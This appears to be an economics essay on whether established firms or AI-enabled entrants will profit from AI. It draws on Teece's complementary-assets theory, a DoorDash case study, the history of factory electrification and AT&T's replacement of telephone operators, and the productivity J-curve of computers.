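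The table shows who is likely to profit in each case, treating specialised and co-specialised assets together.

| | Generic assets | Specialised assets that other firms own |
|---|---|---|
| Invention is hard to copy | The inventor hires what it needs and keeps most of the profit | The inventor has time to build or buy the assets |
| Invention is easy to copy | Many firms copy it, and competition passes much of the gain to customers | The assets' owners can take most of the profit |

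AI coding agents move much ordinary software into the bottom row, because a rival can rebuild it quickly. A firm's protection then depends on its other assets. The boiler company's vans are generic, so a newcomer can lease the same model, but its ten years of notes on which parts failed in which house are specialised, and no newcomer can buy them unless the company sells.

Teece adds that complementary assets matter little while a product's design is still changing. Firms compete on design at first, and low-cost production and distribution become decisive once one design becomes the standard. Many AI products are still at the early stage, with companies trying out chat windows, text messages and agents that act on their own. A start-up that does well today may therefore lose its lead later, as EMI did after 1975.

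### What typesetters kept and lost

Owning the right assets helps only while they stay valuable. *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction* (Tripsas, 1997) follows the makers of typesetting machines, which printers used to arrange text for the page, through three radical changes in technology between 1886 and 1990. Established makers invested in the new machines, but their versions were often worse than the newcomers'.

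Tripsas found that specialised complementary assets had protected the old firms, whose technical skill alone would probably not have saved them. The best known of these assets were their libraries of typefaces, which printers wanted to keep using on whichever machine they bought next. The firms survived technical changes that left such assets valuable, and lost ground when a change also reduced the assets' value. The study covers only one industry, but it spans a century and separates technical skill from other assets better than a single case like EMI's can.

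AI has similarly uneven effects on the assets that protect established firms. Call centres protect them less now that a start-up can rent an AI agent, but depots near customers keep their value. Cozzolino and Rothaermel (2018) conclude that when a new technology replaces assets such as distribution and sales, established firms do best by cooperating with one another against the entrants. Boiler companies, for example, might set up a joint booking service before their customers start booking through a newcomer's app.

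### The AI industry's own assets

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, apply Teece's theory to the companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other AI products run. They expect that neither patents nor secrecy will keep newcomers out for long. They still predict that a few firms will dominate, because those firms control six complementary assets:

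- the computing hardware
- the capacity to run models for users
- safety and governance procedures
- the benchmarks that measure models
- large amounts of private training data
- feedback from users, which improves a model and so attracts more users

New companies would then mostly build applications on top of other firms' models, as app developers do on smartphones. Azoulay and his co-authors suggest that governments could prevent this by breaking up control of the assets or helping firms share them. They also see some hope in a "rogue" technology giant, such as Meta, that gives its models away to weaken its rivals.

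The economist Gans has written a book arguing that complementary assets make established firms less vulnerable than people think, but he doubts anyone can tell in advance which assets will matter. In the 1990s he and many others expected the companies that owned the lines into people's homes to win the internet, and regulators worked hard to open up those networks. The biggest winner was Google, which did not yet exist when the debate started. It won by solving the internet's worst problem, the difficulty of finding anything. Gans thinks the winner in AI will likewise be whoever solves its biggest problem, but he doesn't know what that is.

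The leading model makers fit neither account neatly. OpenAI and Anthropic were young companies, but they raised about $14 billion in the first three quarters of 2023, much of it from Microsoft and Amazon, which own the kind of computing capacity Azoulay and his co-authors had in mind. Smaller companies also depend on the giants. Impink (2026), in *The Role of Complementary Technical Asset in Scaling*, surveyed 669 start-ups that produce AI and found that access to large firms' data processes and infrastructure makes it easier to enter the industry but doesn't remove the barriers to growing large. Start-ups' ties to large suppliers were also correlated with their plans for growth and for selling the company. A survey can't show which caused which, but the customer service company Fin, which agreed to sell itself to Salesforce, fits the pattern.

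All this concerns who will profit from supplying AI. The concentration of computing power does little to protect a boiler company, because the suppliers sell the same models to it and to its newest rival. The suppliers might later raise their prices or enter other industries. If they entered the boiler industry, the company would face a much stronger competitor than a start-up.

### Could anyone build another DoorDash?

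DoorDash, the largest food delivery company in the United States, is the main example of a company that AI ruins in Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). The essay, published on February 22, is written as a memo from June 2028, and Citrini called it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the scenario, coding agents let a competent developer launch a working delivery app within weeks, and dozens do. The new apps pass 90% to 95% of the delivery fee to the drivers, who watch for jobs from twenty or thirty apps on a single screen. DoorDash's profit margins shrink to almost nothing.

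DoorDash's shares closed 6.6% lower the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *IBM, DoorDash shares drop as tech selloff continues* (2026). But there was other bad news that day. President Trump had announced new tariffs, IBM fell 13% after Anthropic published a post about modernising old code, and the S&P 500 lost more than 1%. The fall is therefore weak evidence of how many investors believed the DoorDash scenario. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, published a rebuttal of the essay's economics (Lichtenberg, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, 2026). The DoorDash argument can be judged without settling what happens to the whole economy.

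On an earnings call covered in Restaurant Business' *Why DoorDash isn't afraid of AI shopping agents*, DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, argued that choosing a meal and paying for it are only the first steps, because someone has to fix the problem when a driver is late or an item is missing. His evidence was Order with Google, which let people order from Google's search results and maps while delivery companies did the rest. It brought restaurants several times as much traffic as DoorDash did, but its customers were much less likely to come back. Google scaled it back in 2024. Xu gave no retention figures, and people who find a restaurant through a search may be less loyal however well the delivery goes. Still, the case shows that a company with far more visitors than DoorDash could fail to keep them as delivery customers.

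Max Levchin, a co-founder of PayPal who now runs the lender Affirm, thinks DoorDash is "quite safe" because its staff called restaurants, negotiated with the owners and collected the menus. Shibu (2026), in *The CEO of a $19.9 Billion Startup Says Businesses Are In Danger*, reports that Levchin considers companies that only sell software "very vulnerable", unless they have something nobody else owns, such as data. The newsletter writer Ben Thompson also expects DoorDash to be fine, according to a summary on Stratechery's *DoorDash* page. He argues that the company built a new market, which customers, restaurants and drivers all choose to use.

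Betteridge (2026), in *The fundamental error that doesn't exist*, objects that a company may serve its customers well while growing and still exploit them once it dominates. Betteridge's example is Uber, which raised prices after cheap rides had weakened its competitors. This is a fair criticism of Thompson's view of monopoly, but it doesn't show that DoorDash is easy to displace. If anything, a company that can raise prices without losing customers is well protected, though high prices also make it easier for entrants to undercut it.

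Teece's categories help explain why people disagree about this. A single courier is a generic asset, because a car and a phone work equally well for any app, and many restaurants already list their menus on several apps. Citrini would have a strong case if a delivery company needed nothing more, but it also needs enough couriers near the right restaurants at seven in the evening, enough orders to keep them there and enough restaurants to attract the orders. Couriers, customers and restaurants each wait for the others to join. The blogger benn, in *The best is still hard to be*, doubts that dozens of amateur developers could each recruit a network like DoorDash's nine million drivers. A screen that combines thirty apps would help entrants recruit couriers, who could accept an occasional job from a tiny company without waiting around for it, but it would not bring entrants any customers.

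### What free software would save

Suppose it costs an established delivery company $10 to handle an order, not counting the food. The courier gets $18 an hour and makes three deliveries an hour, which comes to $6 an order. Software costs $1.50, and customer service, refunds, marketing and dealing with restaurants cost the other $2.50. If coding agents made software free, an entrant could cut its cost by at most 15%, to $8.50.

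| Company | Courier | Service, marketing and restaurants | Software | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established company today | $6.00 | $2.50 | $1.50 | $10.00 |
| Entrant with equally busy couriers | $6.00 | $2.50 | $0 | $8.50 |
| Entrant whose couriers make two deliveries an hour | $9.00 | $2.50 | $0 | $11.50 |
| Established company with free software | $6.00 | $2.50 | $0 | $8.50 |

An entrant with few orders will probably have couriers who spend more time waiting or driving between jobs. If each courier makes two deliveries an hour, the entrant pays $9 per delivery. As the weak-link argument predicts, its total cost is then higher than the established company's even though its software is free. It needs about 2.4 deliveries an hour to match the established company's cost, or three once that company also uses coding agents.

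The 15% limit applies to cost, but an entrant can also charge less by accepting a smaller profit. DoorDash does not seem to leave much room for this. Google Finance listed earnings of $2.41 a share and 412 million shares in November 2026, or almost $1 billion a year. At nearly a billion orders a quarter, that is roughly 25 cents an order, while the average order in late 2025 was worth about $33. DoorDash probably earns more than this in its established markets, because some of its spending goes on expansion. But investors were paying around $168 a share, about 70 times annual earnings, which makes sense only if they expected profits to grow a lot.

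AI could also reduce costs other than software. If AI agents halved a customer service bill of $1 an order, the possible saving in the example would rise from 15% to 20%. The $6 paid to the courier would remain until a machine could make the delivery.

### Customers who send an agent

The more serious threat in Citrini's essay comes from AI agents that shop on people's behalf. Many hungry people open DoorDash out of habit, because it is on their phone. "An agent doesn't have a home screen," Citrini writes. An agent can compare DoorDash, Uber Eats, the restaurant's own website and twenty new apps every time, and pick the cheapest. Entrants would no longer need to advertise for years to become familiar names.

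Asianet Newsable's *DoorDash Moat Under Threat?* (2026) reports an estimate by Alap Shah, the essay's co-author, that DoorDash takes about 25% of an order, while an AI app could deal directly with restaurants for about 7% and auction the delivery to drivers. The comparison overstates the AI app's advantage if DoorDash's 25% also helps to pay for delivery. According to DoorDash, merchants made nearly $75 billion in sales through the company in 2025 and couriers earned over $20 billion, probably including some tips. That is at least $26 for every $100 of sales. Auctions might reduce courier pay a little, but drivers would still expect to be paid.

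Even if DoorDash kept every delivery, agents could take much of its profit. MBI Deep Dives' *Solving the "DoorDash Problem"* quotes Nilay Patel of The Verge, who describes DoorDash becoming a "commodity provider of sandwiches" because an agent ignores advertisements, loyalty schemes and suggestions to add a dessert. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told Patel that he would let agents book rides for free at first and then measure the results. Uber would pay a commission to an agent that brought new customers, but he would "charge a lot of money" if the agent only came between Uber and its existing customers. Teece would expect the owner of a scarce asset to behave this way, but Khosrowshahi can do so only while the agent has nowhere better to send its passengers.

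DoorDash's strongest rival might therefore be an AI company with more customers than DoorDash, rather than a lone programmer with none. About 700 million people a week were using ChatGPT when Restaurant Business published its article, while DoorDash had 56 million users a month. More than 60% of those DoorDash users paid $9.99 a month for a membership that includes free delivery. An agent would keep ordering through DoorDash for these members when it is their cheapest choice, as it often is. An agent might also cancel the membership of someone who rarely orders.

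So far, hardly anyone orders through outside AI agents. These agents had placed only several hundred orders on DoorDash since the company began to allow them, while DoorDash handled nearly a billion orders in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Cross (2026), in *DoorDash AI Agent Orders Total Several Hundred*. Citrini's scenario has agents spreading widely in early 2027, so these figures don't yet contradict it, but people would have to change how they order very quickly for it to come true.

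### What DoorDash's assets do for its couriers

DoorDash's couriers are among the assets that keep rivals out, but the company pays them more than $20 billion a year, which gives it a reason to replace them. Mathews (2025), in *DoorDash CEO Tony Xu says path to autonomous deliveries*, reports that Xu, the CEO, said developing autonomous delivery had brought "lots of pain and suffering". On the later call about the company's 2025 results, he said autonomous vehicles were making real deliveries in a couple of markets, according to MarketBeat. The company designed its delivery robot, Dot, partly for the suburbs, and Xu thinks drones could serve rural areas.

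DoorDash's couriers may even make it easier for the company to automate than for an entrant. A new company that has only robots must turn down any order that involves stairs or a difficult car park. DoorDash can give its robots the easy trips, which it can identify from past orders, and send a person on the rest. It can then give the robots more trips as they improve. Customers would notice little, and couriers would have fewer jobs each year. Couriers also lose the work in Citrini's scenario, where competition between apps at first raises their share of the fee and autonomous vehicles then replace them.

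The same applies to firms that own different assets. When Salesforce cut its support staff, its long-standing customers did not have to switch to another supplier, but their loyalty did not protect the jobs of the people who had answered their questions. If an entrant had taken those customers, it might have needed some of the same people.

### When established firms automate early and when they delay

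Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist has less reason to invent than a newcomer, because part of what the monopolist gains replaces profit it already has. Economists call this the replacement effect. Winter's *The Logic of Appropriability* places Teece's theory in a line of thought running from Joseph Schumpeter through Arrow, though Arrow's idea concerns whether a firm will pursue a new technology, while Teece's concerns who profits once a firm has done so.

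Suppose the boiler company earns $1 million a year from service contracts. An AI program that helped owners fix small faults themselves would earn $1.2 million a year but make the contracts pointless. The company would gain only $200,000 a year by launching it, while a newcomer would gain the full $1.2 million. If the program costs $500,000 a year to run, only the newcomer will launch it. But if the company expects a newcomer's launch to cut its contract income to $300,000 a year, and launching first would keep the newcomer out, then launching first is worth $900,000 a year before running costs.

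Citrini relies on this second case. In its scenario, the companies that AI threatens most adopt it fastest, because their shares have collapsed and they can't wait. The essay supports this claim with invented news, dated late 2026, about the software company ServiceNow. The example illustrates how the mechanism might work but isn't evidence that it does.

Automation that only cuts costs is different, because it doesn't threaten a firm's existing profits. A booking program that saves $2 a booking is worth $40,000 a year to an established company with 20,000 bookings and $4,000 to a newcomer with 2,000. If it costs $10,000 to set up, the established company will buy it and the newcomer won't. We would therefore expect established firms to adopt AI early where it does the work of their staff, and to hesitate where it changes what customers buy or how they buy it.

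DoorDash fits the first half of this. Its AI assistant, DashBuddy, answers most questions from people signing up as drivers, and Cross reports that another agent cut the time a grocery reorder takes to load from 16 seconds to two. DoorDash has also been quick to offer AI to customers, launching an agent that takes orders by text message (The News International, *DoorDash now lets you order food by texting an AI agent*, 2026). This carries little risk for DoorDash because the orders stay on its own platform. Orders through its conversational assistant are worth nearly 50% more than others, though this may be because people planning large orders are more likely to use it.

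There is also evidence that existing income can delay an established firm's move to a better product. Gans recalls that Yahoo and LookSmart helped people find things on the early web but made their money by keeping visitors on their own pages. A good search engine sends people away, so building one conflicted with their income. Amazon may face a similar conflict over shopping agents, which don't look at advertisements. MBI Deep Dives puts Amazon's income from advertising and subscriptions at about $113 billion over a year, 3.5 times the operating profit of everything except its cloud business. Amazon's own explanation for resisting outside agents is that they often get prices and delivery dates wrong. The two explanations can both be true, and we will learn more about Amazon's motives if the agents become accurate and it still resists them.

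Some established firms fail to adapt because they lack the right skills, not because they are protecting old profits. The typesetting companies, for example, spent money on each new technology and still built worse machines. An established firm that can buy a good model from a supplier avoids much of that problem, so AI is easier for it to adopt than phototypesetting was for a maker of metal type.

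Even where the replacement effect is strong, it does little to protect workers. It discourages a firm from offering products that undercut its own, but most of the jobs at risk are a cost the firm would like to reduce. Amazon has a reason to keep outside agents off its website, but no such reason to delay using robots in its warehouses.

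## How factories took up electricity and telephone companies replaced operators

The boiler company would need longer to reorganise around a booking program than to buy one, and larger organisations have taken decades to make such changes. American factories began using electric motors in the 1880s but did not get most of their driving power from them until about 1919. AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones, installed its first dial phones in 1919 and replaced its last local switchboard operators in 1978.

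The economist Paul David made the factory example famous in his 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer" (a dynamo is an electricity generator). Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* recounts how he used it to explain the Solow paradox, the puzzle that computers were spreading while productivity hardly grew. Economists call electricity and computing general-purpose technologies because most industries can use them but the payoff depends on further inventions and reorganisation.

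### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory, one engine usually drove all the machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how the engine turned metal shafts that ran along the ceiling for the length of each floor. Leather belts linked these line shafts to the machines below, so the machines had to stand in rows along the shafts. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were working, and when the engine broke, the whole factory stopped.

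Manufacturers replaced this system in stages:

- Electric line shaft drive: A motor took the steam engine's place and turned the same shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. Nothing changed on the factory floor.
- Group drive: Several motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady had 43 of these motors in the early 1890s. Managers could now stop one department while the others kept working, or put departments in separate wings.
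- Unit drive: Each machine had its own motor, and the shafts disappeared. A few manufacturers tried this before 1900, but it became the most common system only after the First World War.

Saving power was a minor part of the gain. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but fuel was only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making a product, so the saving was less than 1% of total cost. Unit drive usually cost more to install than group drive because it needed five to seven times as much motor capacity. Each machine needed a motor large enough for its heaviest work, while grouped machines could share one motor with less total capacity because they rarely all ran under heavy load at once.

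Most of the benefit came from rearranging the factory. Managers could now place machines in the order of production, so workers spent less time moving material. Cranes could run overhead where the belts had been. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that the walls no longer had to support heavy shafts, which made it easier to build light, single-storey plants. At a 1901 engineering meeting, a Columbia professor summarised reports that electric drive often raised output by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. These reports came from enthusiasts for electric drive, so they may describe the best cases.

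Other companies had to change as well. Toolmakers had always built machines to run from a belt, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products for unit drive. A motor raised output only if someone knew how to use it well. From 1905, the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and did the engineering and installation for free.

### The productivity surge of the 1920s

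Devine gives the figures in this table, in which output, hours worked and output per hour all equal 100 in 1879.

| Year | Electric share of driving power | Output | Hours worked | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 270 | 184 | 146 |
| 1909 | 25% | 426 | 256 | 167 |
| 1919 | 53% | 598 | 320 | 187 |
| 1929 | 78% | 980 | 305 | 322 |

Output per hour rose 12% between 1909 and 1919 and 72% in the following decade. Total factor productivity in manufacturing, which had grown less than 1% a year for about three decades, grew more than 5% a year in the 1920s. David and Wright found that growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. Separate inventions in each industry would not easily explain such a broad change, which came just as unit drive was spreading.

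The labour market was also changing. More than a million European immigrants a year had arrived in the decade before 1914, until war and then new laws ended mass immigration. Industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, so employers had a strong reason to save labour and keep reliable workers. David and Wright treat this as a separate development that happened to coincide with electrification, and we can't tell from national figures how much of the 72% each contributed.

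The surge in output per hour did not cause a comparable loss of factory work. If output had stayed at its 1919 level, factories in 1929 would have needed 42% fewer hours. Output rose 64% instead, so total hours fell only 5%. But the losses were much larger for some workers.

### Evidence from factories with cheap power

Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, doubt that factories needed decades to benefit from electricity. Early power lines couldn't carry electricity far at a reasonable cost, so factories near hydroelectric plants had cheap power long before most others. The researchers used this difference to separate the effect of electricity from national trends. They compared growth in output per worker between industries that had used a lot of power in 1890 and industries that had used little, then checked whether the difference was larger in counties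 within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant.

The additional gain for an industry that used a lot of power was about 4% by 1900 and about 11% by 1920, where it remained until 1940. When the researchers ignored location and compared industries across the country, they found no gain until 1930, much as earlier studies had. They conclude that the main barrier was the price of electricity, or the lack of any supply, rather than the need to reorganise.

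One example is a textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, that turned to hydroelectric power because the river bank was too steep for a water wheel to drive the machinery directly. General Electric designed motors for the mill that were at least six times as powerful as any the company had built before, and they were running by 1894. The need for new inventions is a common explanation for slow adoption, but this mill got the motors it needed quickly. By 1895, about 10% of manufacturing patents already mentioned electricity.

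Factories with cheap power reorganised within about ten years. They invested in more equipment per worker, changed the mix of workers they employed and had a wider variety of jobs. Reorganisation may therefore have been necessary but not very slow.

Because this method compares counties, it can't detect improvements that reached all of them equally. The advantage of being near a hydroelectric plant stopped growing after 1920, just as national productivity took off. The study shows that early users gained quickly, but it can't explain the much larger surge of the 1920s. Perhaps cheap power brought modest gains wherever it was available, and unit drive in new buildings later brought larger ones almost everywhere.

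The data also group factories by county and industry, so they don't show whether owners converted old factories or built new ones. Damron's *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) studies individual manufacturers in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Those that electrified raised their productivity and output compared with those that did not. Average wages rose too, although Damron describes the effects on workers as mixed.

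### Which factory workers lost

Skilled craftsmen lost the most ground. Fiszbein and colleagues found that in the industries and places that electrified early, craftsmen became a smaller share of the workforce and low-skilled production workers became a larger one. The new equipment was sometimes meant to do this. In 1899, a patent applicant promised that a glass-making machine would "dispense with a number of skilled workmen". On average, electricity created more jobs than it destroyed, but the new jobs paid less.

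The effect on employment depended on firm size. Where firms had been small, they responded to electricity by producing more and hiring more people, and the number of firms rose. Where firms had been large, output per worker rose quickly but employment grew little, and both craftsmen's share of jobs and the number of firms fell. Fiszbein and colleagues argue that large firms faced less competition, so they could keep the savings as profit instead of cutting prices to sell more. This is plausible, but they had no direct data on profit margins in each county and used firm size as a substitute.

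Electricity also drew people out of farming. *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?*, by Gaggl and colleagues, estimates that the average expansion of high-voltage lines between 1910 and 1940 raised the share of machine operatives in a county's workforce by 3.3 percentage points and cut the share of farmers by 2.1 points. Electrifying a factory could therefore lower a craftsman's status while giving a farmhand a job.

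### Why AT&T needed so long

Early telephone callers told an operator whom they wanted to reach, and the operator connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1889, Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine that could make these connections. According to a popular story, he suspected the local operator, a rival undertaker's wife, of redirecting his calls.

AT&T had good reasons to replace its operators with machines. A network of n subscribers has n × (n − 1)/2 possible connections, which is over a billion for 45,000 subscribers. The number of operators a city needed grew faster than its number of telephones. By the 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and more than half of its workers were operators. It also had plenty of capital and made its own equipment. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross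 (2021) ask why automating a single task still took so long.

Part of their answer is that operators did much more than plug in wires. They timed calls, wrote the tickets that AT&T used for billing, and helped callers who were lost or had an emergency. Almost every other part of the business had grown up around them, so AT&T had to change much more than the switchboard:

| What operators made possible | What AT&T changed |
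|---|---|
| Callers asked for an exchange by name | Telephone numbers, directories and dials |
| Operators noticed problems and helped callers | Information and emergency services, and the way staff monitored calls |
| Customers needed no training | Handsets, plus lessons in dialling through newspapers, films and demonstrations |
| Operators' wages were the main cost that varied with the number of calls | Accounting, and prices that regulators had to approve |

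Telephone numbers were also an obstacle to replacing operators. Callers in large cities used to give the name of an exchange and four digits, but a dial had only ten positions and could not take a name. AT&T printed letters beside the digits so that callers could dial the first three letters of the exchange. To reach the Murray exchange, for example, they dialed 687.

The machines also had to improve. AT&T's tests in the early 1900s found that automatic switching saved little money and did not improve service. The machines took about another decade to match operators on speed and accuracy, and in 1917 AT&T began to recommend them for large cities with several exchanges. Much of the delay before 1919 was therefore technical, but some of the technical work resulted from the old organisation, since engineers had to build equipment that let automatic exchanges work with manual ones.

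Once AT&T had a working method, it moved fairly fast at first. Dial service covered 32% of its system by 1930 and 60% by 1940, but the rest took another 38 years. The Depression and the Second World War slowed the work, but Feigenbaum and Gross consider these interruptions too short to explain the delay and point to the small size of the remaining exchanges. Automatic switching mainly kept costs from rising as a network became more complex, so a small town had little to gain from it until equipment improved or the town grew.

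### Did monopoly slow AT&T down?

AT&T was a regulated monopoly from 1913, and regulators limited its return on capital. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that regulation probably encouraged AT&T to automate, even though the limit could have weakened its interest in cutting costs. They reason that AT&T could use spending on equipment to justify higher prices. If its profit margins were fixed, it could increase profits only by serving more customers, and manual switchboards limited that growth. The argument is reasonable, but AT&T had no competitor of similar size, so we can't observe how quickly it would have automated if it had faced one.

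Some smaller companies adopted automatic switching before AT&T did. After the original Bell patents expired in 1894, thousands of independent telephone companies entered the business, and a handful installed Strowger's switches, especially in rural exchanges where it was hard to staff a switchboard all night. AT&T studied several independent systems before converting its own.

The independents had the new machines first but did not displace AT&T. AT&T bought many of the independents and refused to connect others to its network, so their customers could not reach its much larger number of subscribers. By 1932 AT&T served nearly 80% of American telephones. Its network was the kind of specialised asset that Teece describes, and it gave AT&T time to catch up. Companies without such an asset would have less time to reorganise.

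### What happened to the operators

Within each exchange, the change was sudden. At midnight on June 4, 1978, for example, dial service replaced the local operators on Santa Catalina Island, the last place in AT&T's system to switch. AT&T's engineers expected automatic switching to reduce the need for operators by 70% to 80%. Exchanges hired temporary staff for the months before the change because the jobs would not last.

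For years, these losses did not show up in national figures. Judging by the 1920 census, about 140,000 people worked as operators in the telephone industry that year. By 1930 there were nearly 190,000, even though AT&T had converted almost a third of its system to automatic switching. Growth in telephone use created more jobs in some cities than automation removed in others.

*Answering the Call of Automation*, by Feigenbaum and Gross, compares cities that replaced their telephone operators, most of whom were young women, at different times. Women who reached working age after their city made the change were no less likely to have a job. Clerical and service work grew enough to make up for the lost operator jobs, and some of it was in new kinds of work. But when Feigenbaum and Gross used family-history records to follow existing operators from one census to the next, they found that ten years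 later these women were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work.

Call centres may follow a similar pattern. The operators' history suggests that applicants whom call centres no longer hire can do well if other entry-level work is growing. Experienced workers have more to lose if a company closes a whole call centre at once.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) conclude in *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* that local economies can adjust to such a shock fairly quickly. Conversable Economist's *Telephone Operators* (2024) adds that some workers may need unemployment insurance and training during the transition, but the long-term answer is growth in other jobs.

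As Mazeika and colleagues argued about the calculator, that answer depends on there being other jobs that the same technology can't do. An automatic switch couldn't type a letter or serve lunch, but an AI agent that takes over telephone work may also be able to do a typist's job. The operators' history is therefore better evidence about the harm to people already in a job than about how easily the next generation will find other work.

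### How much of the delay came from reorganisation?

David and Wright attribute most of factories' delay in adopting electricity before the 1920s to old plants that still worked. Suppose an old factory can make an item for $100 in wages, materials and power, and the building is already paid for. A new electric factory could make the item for $85, plus $20 for construction. At $105 in total, the new factory costs more, so the owner keeps the old one. But a firm that needs more space has to pay for a new building anyway. If an old-style building also costs $20 an item, making the item there costs $120, so the firm builds the electric factory.

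Devine notes that electric utilities found it easier to sell to firms building new plants than to firms that already made their own power. Strong investment in the 1920s gave many more firms a chance to start afresh. The age of buildings and the need to reorganise are hard to separate here, because the old layout was part of the building.

Power prices also mattered. American utilities' prices fell substantially in real terms after 1914 to 1917, and factories then began to buy most of their electricity instead of generating it. Britain built large regional networks later, and built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s, British factories had nearly caught up with American ones in using electric power. David and Wright attribute this speed partly to Britain's ability to copy methods that American firms had worked out by trial and error.

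However, British productivity grew much less than American productivity had in the 1920s. David and Wright suspect that American firms had more suitable managers and more high-school graduates who could learn new routines. A country could evidently install the motors faster than it could learn to use them well. Firms also pay for reorganisation before they benefit from it, which can temporarily lower measured productivity, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

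Some of these obstacles are much weaker for AI. An office does not have to wait for a power line to use a chatbot, and it can usually change who does what without putting up a new building. Its old software may be harder to replace, but few companies have to keep software as long as they would keep a factory building. Companies adopting AI still need to redesign jobs. Factories with cheap power did this in about ten years, and AT&T converted almost a third of its system in the 11 years after its first dial phones. This suggests that reorganisation alone might delay a large company by about a decade, compared with four decades for the factories and nine decades between Strowger's invention and the last manual exchange.

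Even a decade is a rough guess from two industries. David and Wright warn against using the path of electrification to predict that of computers, because the speed depends on policies and business decisions that nobody has made yet. AI might also help with the redesign, as electric motors could not, for example by writing the software that connects a booking program to the technicians' calendars. But companies whose AI needs depots, chargers or robots still have to build things, so the factories' slower timetable is more relevant to them.

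## How firms took up computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could "see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", an observation known as the Solow paradox. David tried to explain the paradox with the history of electric motors. Output per hour in US businesses grew about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s until 1995, about 2.8% a year from then until 2004, and only 1.3% a year in the following decade.

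Computers are a closer parallel to AI than electric motors are, because many of them went into offices.

### What companies changed besides the machines

In *Computing Productivity* (2003), Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt compared the growth of computer stock with the growth of output at 527 large US firms from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, computers added about as much output as they cost, but over five to seven years they added up to five times as much. Brynjolfsson and Hitt argue that firms spent those years changing how they worked, so the longer comparison also includes the benefit of those changes. Errors in the data may explain part of the gap, since they distort one-year comparisons more than long ones.

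The changes also cost more than the machines. In *Beyond Computation* (2000), Brynjolfsson and Hitt cite a typical cost of $20.5 million for installing SAP R/3, a program that large companies used to run their finances, orders and stock. Hardware made up less than 4% of this and software about 16%. Much of the rest went to consultants who redesigned the company's procedures and trained its workers. The company therefore spent about four dollars on reorganisation for every dollar on hardware and software, not counting its own managers' time.

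*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) cites an earlier finding that each dollar of computers a firm owned was associated with as much as $11.80 of its stock market value. The computers themselves account for only one of those dollars, so investors may also have been valuing assets that don't appear in the accounts, such as trained staff and better procedures. But the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about $4, and well-run firms may both buy more computers and have higher share prices for other reasons.

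Timothy Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) combined data on computers at about 300 large US firms with a survey of how those firms organised work, such as whether teams made their own decisions. Firms with more computers tended to delegate more and to employ more educated people. Firms that had both computers and the new way of working were about 5% more productive than firms with neither, while those that bought computers without changing how they worked could end up worse off.

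These comparisons can't rule out that good managers simply do everything well. *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), by Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen, has a better test. European companies also bought computers, yet Europe had no productivity surge after 1995. The paper compares workplaces in Britain and finds that those owned by American multinationals got more out of their computers than those owned by other multinationals. Computers in British workplaces became more productive after American companies took the workplaces over, while takeovers by other multinationals did not have the same effect. American buyers may have picked workplaces that were about to improve, but the result is hard to explain by the machines alone. The paper attributes most of the advantage to stricter management of people, including how firms promote, reward and dismiss them.

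### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics count the wages of people who reorganise a company but usually leave out what they create. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' theory of the J-curve is based on this omission.

Suppose the boiler company has 100 employees who complete 10,000 jobs a year. For two years, they spend a tenth of their time setting up a new booking system. They clean up customer records, put the technicians' calendars into software, write new procedures and train one another. The company completes only 9,000 jobs a year, so measured productivity falls from 100 jobs per employee to 90. But this measure leaves out the work on the new system. If that work is worth as much as the 1,000 jobs a year the company gave up, true productivity is still equivalent to 100 jobs per employee.

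In the fourth year, everyone returns to normal work and the system helps them complete 11,000 jobs. Measured productivity jumps to 110. This is too high, because the company is using an asset that the statistics don't count. If interest and wear on the system cost the equivalent of 500 jobs a year, as they might for a machine, true productivity is 105.

| Year | Jobs completed | Unmeasured investment | Cost of using the system | Measured jobs per employee | True jobs per employee |
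|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| 4 | 11,000 | 0 | 500 | 110 | 105 |

The dip is partly a statistical artifact, but the company does lose the income from 2,000 jobs and needs two more years to make up for it. A company short of cash might give up before then.

For the whole economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate how much productivity growth the statistics miss each year:

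Missed growth = h × s × (i − k)

Here h is the hidden investment that goes with each dollar of measured investment, s is measured investment as a share of output, i is the growth rate of measured investment, and k is the growth rate of the existing stock. Suppose firms make nine dollars of hidden investment for each dollar they spend on software, software spending is 2% of output, and it grows 8% a year while the stock grows 5%. The statistics then miss 9 × 0.02 × 0.03, or about half a percentage point of growth a year. They miss no growth once investment grows no faster than the stock.

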